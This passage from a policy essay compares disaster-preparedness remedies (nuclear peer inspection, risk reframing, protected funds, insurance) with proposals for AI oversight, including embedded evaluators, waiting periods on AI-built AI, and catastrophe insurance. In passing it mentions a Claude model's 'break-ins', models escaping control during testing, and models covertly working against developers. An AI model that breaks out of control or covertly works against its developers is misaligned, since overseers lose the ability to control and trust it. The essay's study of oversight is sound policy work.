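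INPO doesn't publish the grades, but company heads learn one another's results at a yearly meeting. Plants with poor grades also pay more for insurance from the industry's own insurer. An executive therefore loses money and standing among peers when inspectors find problems, even if no accident has happened. This helps correct both optimism about one's own plant and the weak personal incentives that arise when many people share responsibility.

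Companies usually dislike showing their weaknesses to others in the same business. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains why nuclear plant owners agreed to do so. They believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them and perhaps close the whole industry. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute to compensation if the damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own insurance. Most of the companies had regional monopolies at the time, so sharing information gave away few commercial advantages. They also hoped to avoid stricter government regulation.

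Pressure from other companies was not always enough. INPO complained for years about poor management at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Little changed until 1987, when the government regulator shut the plant after learning that control room staff were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its managers were failing, and the company's top executives left.

Plants became much more reliable after INPO's creation. The average reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980 and well under one a year by 2000. The institute's budget was around $100 million a year in 2010, a small amount for an industry with about a hundred reactors. But INPO wasn't the only cause of the improvement. The government regulator also became stricter after 1979, and companies had a commercial reason to improve because reactors that rarely shut down earn more money.

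Inspectors can also miss the same problems as the people they inspect. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still contained the high-pressure coolant. Neither INPO nor the government regulator had noticed the damage.

### One per cent a year, or 22% over 25 years

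The easiest way to stop people neglecting a small risk is to describe it differently. The economist Howard Kunreuther, who spent decades studying why people don't insure against disasters, suggested describing a risk over the period for which people expect to live with it. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 22% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵) of flooding at least once in 25 years. Both figures describe the same risk, but people are more likely to treat 1% as if it were zero.

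In 1978, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people were more favourable towards seat belts when they read about the risk over a lifetime of driving instead of a single trip. A driver had about a 1-in-3.5-million chance of dying on any one trip, but about a 1% chance over a lifetime. In a 2006 study of flood risk in Switzerland, Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher found that people also thought a flood more dangerous when they read about the risk over decades instead of a single year. These studies measured opinions and intentions, not what people later did.

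Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Kunreuther tested choices with real money at stake in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (2020). In six experiments, people were more willing to pay for protection when they saw the risk added up over a longer period. The effect persisted when they made the decision repeatedly and saw the results each time, even though people often stop paying attention to stated odds once they have experience of their own. But when the risk was added up over very long periods, people became less sensitive to its size, so the method may make them more worried without making them better at telling a large risk from a small one.

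Restating a small yearly risk over a longer period seems to have limited effect outside experiments. American officials have long told homeowners that a 1% yearly flood risk means a 26% chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage, but many households in flood zones still have no flood insurance.

A homeowner may well keep a house for 25 years, but a president will leave office long before then and may ignore most of the 22%. Nobody appears to have tested whether the longer period changes how much ministers spend.

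### When the lesson wears off

NASA grounded the space shuttle for 32 months after the Challenger disaster. It redesigned the faulty booster joints and set up a safety office outside the shuttle programme. The shuttle then made 87 flights without losing a crew, and managers gradually went back to treating success as evidence of safety.

About 82 seconds after launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit its left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing when Columbia returned to Earth on February 1, and all seven people aboard died. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, including one three months before, and managers had come to see the strikes as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not obtain any.

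The Columbia accident investigation board blamed NASA's culture as well as the foam, and compared that culture with the one before Challenger. It found that safety staff depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. NASA had also cut the shuttle's workforce in the 1990s and pressed managers to meet a February 2004 deadline for part of the space station. The safety office created after Challenger still existed, but it had little power to stop a flight.

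Preparation for pandemics has faded even more quickly. In 2006, when a bird flu outbreak was worrying governments, California began spending more than $200 million on emergency medical supplies. The state bought three mobile hospitals, 2,400 ventilators and about 50 million protective masks. In 2011 it faced a budget deficit and stopped paying for their upkeep, which saved no more than $5.8 million a year, as the *Los Angeles Times* and the news organisation Reveal reported in 2020. By the time Covid-19 arrived, the state had given the equipment away or let it deteriorate.

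The federal government made a similar mistake. It handed out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never replaced most of them. In early 2020 the national stockpile held around 12 million usable ones, while health officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. The main federal grant for state and local emergency preparedness fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, before adjusting for inflation.

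These programmes depended on yearly budgets, so legislators could cut them in any quiet year. Covid-19 hasn't ended this pattern. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 vaccine projects worth almost $500 million that used mRNA, the technology behind some of the fastest Covid-19 vaccines. The department argued that the technology didn't work well enough against respiratory infections, but many scientists disagreed. Distrust of these vaccines may therefore explain the cut better than fading memories of the pandemic.

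### Why the successes may mislead

Most preparations that did not follow a disaster were cheap. The asteroid survey cost a few million dollars a year for much of its first decade, and budget uplifts cost almost nothing to calculate. The Dutch fund is the main exception, but the Netherlands already had a long history of floods and an established flood defence system. Most of the other expensive preparations followed deaths or a frightening accident.

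Even these cases may give too favourable a picture, because successes are easier to find than failures. A programme that survives has staff who write its history and researchers who study it, while a proposal that never passes or a fund that a finance ministry quietly empties leaves far fewer records. Suppose 50 governments set up protected funds and only five of the funds last. Someone who studied those five would find that every well-prepared government had a protected fund, and might miss the 45 funds that failed.

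A protected fund can also survive without achieving its purpose. In 1982 the United States created the Nuclear Waste Fund to pay for permanent disposal of used fuel from nuclear power plants. The fund holds more than $40 billion, but the country still has nowhere to bury the waste, largely because politicians could not agree on a site.

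## Would those remedies work for a state in an AI race?

The sea doesn't rise any faster while the Dutch stop to strengthen a dyke, but a state that stops to make its AI safer may fall behind a rival. Governments that prepared well for rare disasters in other fields didn't have this problem, and they usually had other advantages too:

| What the remedies relied on | Example | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
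| A known frequency or a physical model | Tide records, asteroid orbits | Only for small failures |
| An assessor independent of the project's sponsor | Inspections of nuclear plants | Partly, with the companies' permission |
| Money protected from yearly budgets | The Dutch Delta Fund | Not in the United States; Britain sets its institute's budget four years ahead |
| No rival who gains from delay | Nearly every case | No |

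The Dutch could use old tide records because storms change slowly, but AI models change every few months. After Claude's break-ins, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Even if the search missed nothing, the result shows only that such events occur in fewer than about one in 160 million transcripts, at 95% confidence, and it can't show how a stronger model will behave.

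Congress could create a protected fund for AI safety without knowing the probability of disaster, and it could give an assessor legal powers. Competition from a rival state is harder to deal with, because no government can end it by passing a law.

### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's, but belongs to another organisation. The evaluator checks the company's estimate of its own risks, to correct for optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company admit a team of such evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

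In October, Anthropic gave this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all the evidence that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so outsiders should see it and publish their conclusions. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and can use the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

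METR had already shown it would criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was little risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion, and expected the company to publish a revised report.

The first report under the new arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much the limits on publication matter. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. They could disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing.

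On November 27, the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the missing material. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic would not give the committee the full report because the information could help other developers speed up. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Legislators can therefore read an independent assessor's conclusion but not check it, even in a country whose government tests Anthropic's models.

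Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts people from those companies. Anthropic can also take back any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote this a month before the new access began. The May review is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it, but the point about authority still holds, because METR, unlike a government bank examiner, cannot stay if the company wants it to leave.

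OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations with narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it will have six people at OpenAI for four months.
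- METR will study misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse its requests for more access, though Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another AI safety group, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read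 the company's internal messages. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another limit, which is that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

The most serious restriction for the study of AI failure is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A company's strongest model is often unreleased, and a model can escape during testing, before the public has heard of it. Transluce gives its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may correct the company's optimism but doesn't give a government the information it would need to become less optimistic.

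Funding is another weakness. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, twenty times the budget of the US government's testing centre. That money doesn't depend on Congress, but Anthropic could still cut it in a quiet year. Accenture makes money by helping companies and governments use AI, so it has its own reasons to want reassuring results. Transluce avoids part of this problem by refusing payment from OpenAI, so OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

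These arrangements apply to companies, not to defence ministries that build AI in secret. A ministry could still admit evaluators who have security clearance and report to the legislature. Their evaluations would take little time away from development, so a state could admit them even if its rival admitted none.

### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which speed up the work further.

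Amodei's September essay took up the idea and gave an unusual reason for slowing down now. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and nobody could have learned much from them. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, he argues, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In terms of V = Δp × L, he is claiming that the Δp from a delay is no longer close to zero, as it was in 2023.

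*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for a law: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

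A legal waiting period would most help officials who fear blame for a false alarm. Today, a minister who holds back a model has to justify the delay personally. If the law required the delay, officials would instead have to justify skipping it.

The delay might also set research back by less than its full length. According to White's letter, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. If losing the newest model's help brought progress back to that earlier rate, the company would make 45 days' worth of progress at today's speed in 90 days, and so lose the other 45. The true loss would probably be smaller, because older models could go on helping and METR attributes only a majority of the speed-up to AI. But the loss would grow if AI took over more of the research. A country with a lead of several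 months could wait once and stay ahead, but several waits in a row might use up the lead.

Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 roughly indicates how much more a developer will give up if its competitors must do the same. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors did not seem to mind, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

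### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" fits some of Amodei's principles better than others. An audit that cost $20 million would take 0.1% of a company's yearly revenue if that revenue were $20 billion, but 20% if it were $100 million. Compulsory audits could therefore protect large developers unless the law exempted small ones. A speed limit would instead mainly hold back whoever had the strongest model, and competitors could use the time to catch up.

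Sacks had made other objections in September. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he called the growing fear of AI "a panic" and said developers were responsible for safety. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wanted product liability, rather than a system of official approval, to discipline the companies. He told them to slow down if they were worried, without asking for anything in return.

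A state that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Liability doesn't require officials to estimate the risk in advance, and Europe will try it when stricter EU rules on defective products, which also cover software, start to apply on December 9, 2026. But a court can award damages only after the harm, and only up to what the company owns. Liability is therefore better suited to faulty products than to a disaster whose damages would be many times what the developer could pay.

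Amodei's plan has little chance of becoming law soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But any bill would have to survive a presidential veto, which Congress can override only with two-thirds of the votes in each house (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects this to favour lighter rules.

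### Making agencies do the sums

Congress has already tried to make the government consider rare catastrophes. In December 2022 it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The Act required the Department of Homeland Security to assess the risks over the next thirty years, with expert estimates of their likelihood and consequences, and to plan how to keep civilians safe in a catastrophe.

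The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. It concludes that the overall risk has been growing and will probably keep growing over the next decade. RAND treated AI partly as something that could make the other disasters more likely, and also considered the possibility that people could lose power over events.

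The Act makes up for the lack of a memorable AI catastrophe by listing AI alongside dangers that officials already accept. But the listing doesn't require anyone to spend anything. The Act also requires a new assessment only every ten years, which is reasonable for volcanoes but far too slow for AI. RAND finished its work almost two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

Phillips-Robins wanted to change how agencies calculate costs and benefits by amending Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to analyzing federal regulations. The amendment would tell agencies to estimate a rule's effect on catastrophic risk, even if the rule has some other purpose. They would also have to explain their reasoning in words, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can give a misleading answer.

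Many environmental lawyers would prefer the precautionary principle, which calls for strong action against an extreme threat even if nobody knows its probability. Phillips-Robins rejects it, partly because it often gives no clear answer. In an AI race, for example, officials could cite the principle to slow development, because the AI might escape control, or to speed it up, because a rival might win.

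The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023 and lowered the main discount rate to 2%, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke that version and restore the one from 2003, which uses 3% and 7%. Higher rates reduce the calculated value of prevention whose benefits arrive decades later. A dollar of benefit in thirty years is worth 55 cents today at 2%, 41 cents at 3% and 13 cents at 7%.

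Even a perfect circular would not cover most decisions about AI, because it applies only when an agency issues a regulation. The Pentagon doesn't have to follow it when it buys an AI system, and neither does an agency that decides not to regulate. Phillips-Robins proposed separate principles for these other decisions, but they would not be binding.

### Can insurers do the regulating?

Insurance could correct a company's errors about risk without anyone persuading its managers. An insurer who thinks a developer is careless charges it more, so the developer pays this year for a danger that might be years away. Insurance also gives companies a reason to be less careful, since someone else will pay for an accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout examines when insurance makes companies more careful overall.

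Insurers can limit moral hazard by inspecting their customers, setting safety conditions and leaving part of each loss uninsured. They have sometimes paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. They have also failed, by charging too little to win customers or by setting requirements that customers could meet without becoming safer.

Trout expects insurance to do the most good against catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the company's customers, because customers won't punish the company for those accidents and its managers are most likely to misjudge them. Many such companies are also "judgment-proof", meaning they could never pay for all the harm they might do. As an invented example, suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. A safety measure that costs $400 million a year would halve this risk. It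 would save society an expected $2.5 billion a year but the company only $250 million, so the company would refuse. If the law made the company buy $100 billion of cover at a fair premium of $1 billion a year, halving the risk would cut the premium by $500 million, which is more than the measure costs.

This works only if the insurer can tell that the measure halves the risk. Insurers have no long record of AI accidents to base prices on, and they usually exclude such catastrophes from their policies. Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal mandate that covers only a few major developers and only their catastrophic risks. It would encourage them to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Members would pay for one another's accidents, so they would have reason to monitor one another, as American nuclear companies do. The mandate would ban pure captives,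 which are insurers owned by the single company they insure, because a developer that insured itself would again be judging its own risk.

No insurer could cover the largest losses. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, held about $700 billion in capital worldwide at the end of 2024. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuations, a catastrophe that killed most of the population would cost the United States alone about 900 times that amount. Insurers stay solvent because their customers rarely all make claims at once, but an AI that escaped control could harm everyone at the same time and, in the worst case, leave nobody alive to make or pay claims.

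Nuclear power had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In 1957, American insurers could jointly offer $60 million of cover for a reactor, while a government study estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the total of $560 million. Trout's mandate could similarly encourage AI developers to prevent losses up to the policy's limit, but the public would bear the risk of anything larger.

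Insurance also does not correct a government's errors about its own projects, because governments seldom buy insurance and a minister pays no premium for a dangerous military system.

### Changing minds or changing costs

Some of these measures work by correcting leaders' beliefs, and in a race they may have to correct several at once. In the earlier illustration, an alignment programme was worth 1 and the harm from the delay it caused was 0.6, but optimism, a short horizon and shared blame reduced the programme's perceived value to 0.15. An honest assessor who removed all of the optimism would raise that to 0.30. Correcting any two of the three errors would raise it to 0.5 or 0.6, which is still not more than the harm from the delay. The government would have to correct all three before it clearly preferred to run the programme.

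If leaders discount the benefits of winning as heavily as the losses from failure, an honest assessor would be enough to change their decision. Nobody knows how closely the two discounts match, so it is hard to say how much embedded evaluators could achieve alone.

Reducing the delay that alignment work causes avoids the problem, because a programme that causes almost no delay is worth adopting even for a leader who sees little danger. It helps that users also want systems that do as they ask. But someone has to fund the research that reduces the delay, and that person must believe in the danger to some extent. A legal requirement also depends on belief, since legislators have to pass it, and they face the same elections and the same rival as other leaders. With either remedy, supporters need to win the argument only once, perhaps just after a frightening incident, rather than every time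 an agency deploys a model. But a president who never accepted the argument could repeal the law or decline to enforce it.

### If the rival does nothing

| Measure | Bias it addresses | Worth doing if the rival does nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Optimism, misrepresentation | Yes, since they cost little time |
| Waiting periods | Fear of blame for delay | Only with a comfortable lead |
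| Catastrophe assessments and cost-benefit rules | Ignoring small or unfamiliar risks | Yes, but their effect is weak |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers' optimism and limited liability | Yes, up to the limit of the policy |
| A protected safety fund | Short political horizons | Yes |
| Research that makes alignment cheaper | None; it works despite the biases | Yes |

Waiting periods are the only measure in the table that depends heavily on what the rival does. Amodei proposes slowing the rival too, by keeping strict export controls on advanced chips while seeking an agreement with China. A longer lead would let a state wait with less risk of being overtaken, although a rival that feels cornered may become less willing to cooperate. In September 2026, the White House and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small step that delays neither country.

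A state can also reduce the danger from a rival that refuses every safeguard by sharing what it learns about alignment. Suppose China has a 50% chance of building superintelligence first, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does. If Chinese developers adopted a published method because it was cheap, and it cut this risk to 8%, the danger to Americans would fall by one percentage point. At Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuations, that reduction is worth about $6.5 trillion to the United States, counting only American lives.

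Sharing the safety method with China could backfire if it also made Chinese systems more useful, since reliable AI is both safer and better for military planning. Sharing it might also persuade Chinese leaders that racing had become safe enough. A government worried about these risks could first publish methods for testing and containing models, because those add less to what a model can do.
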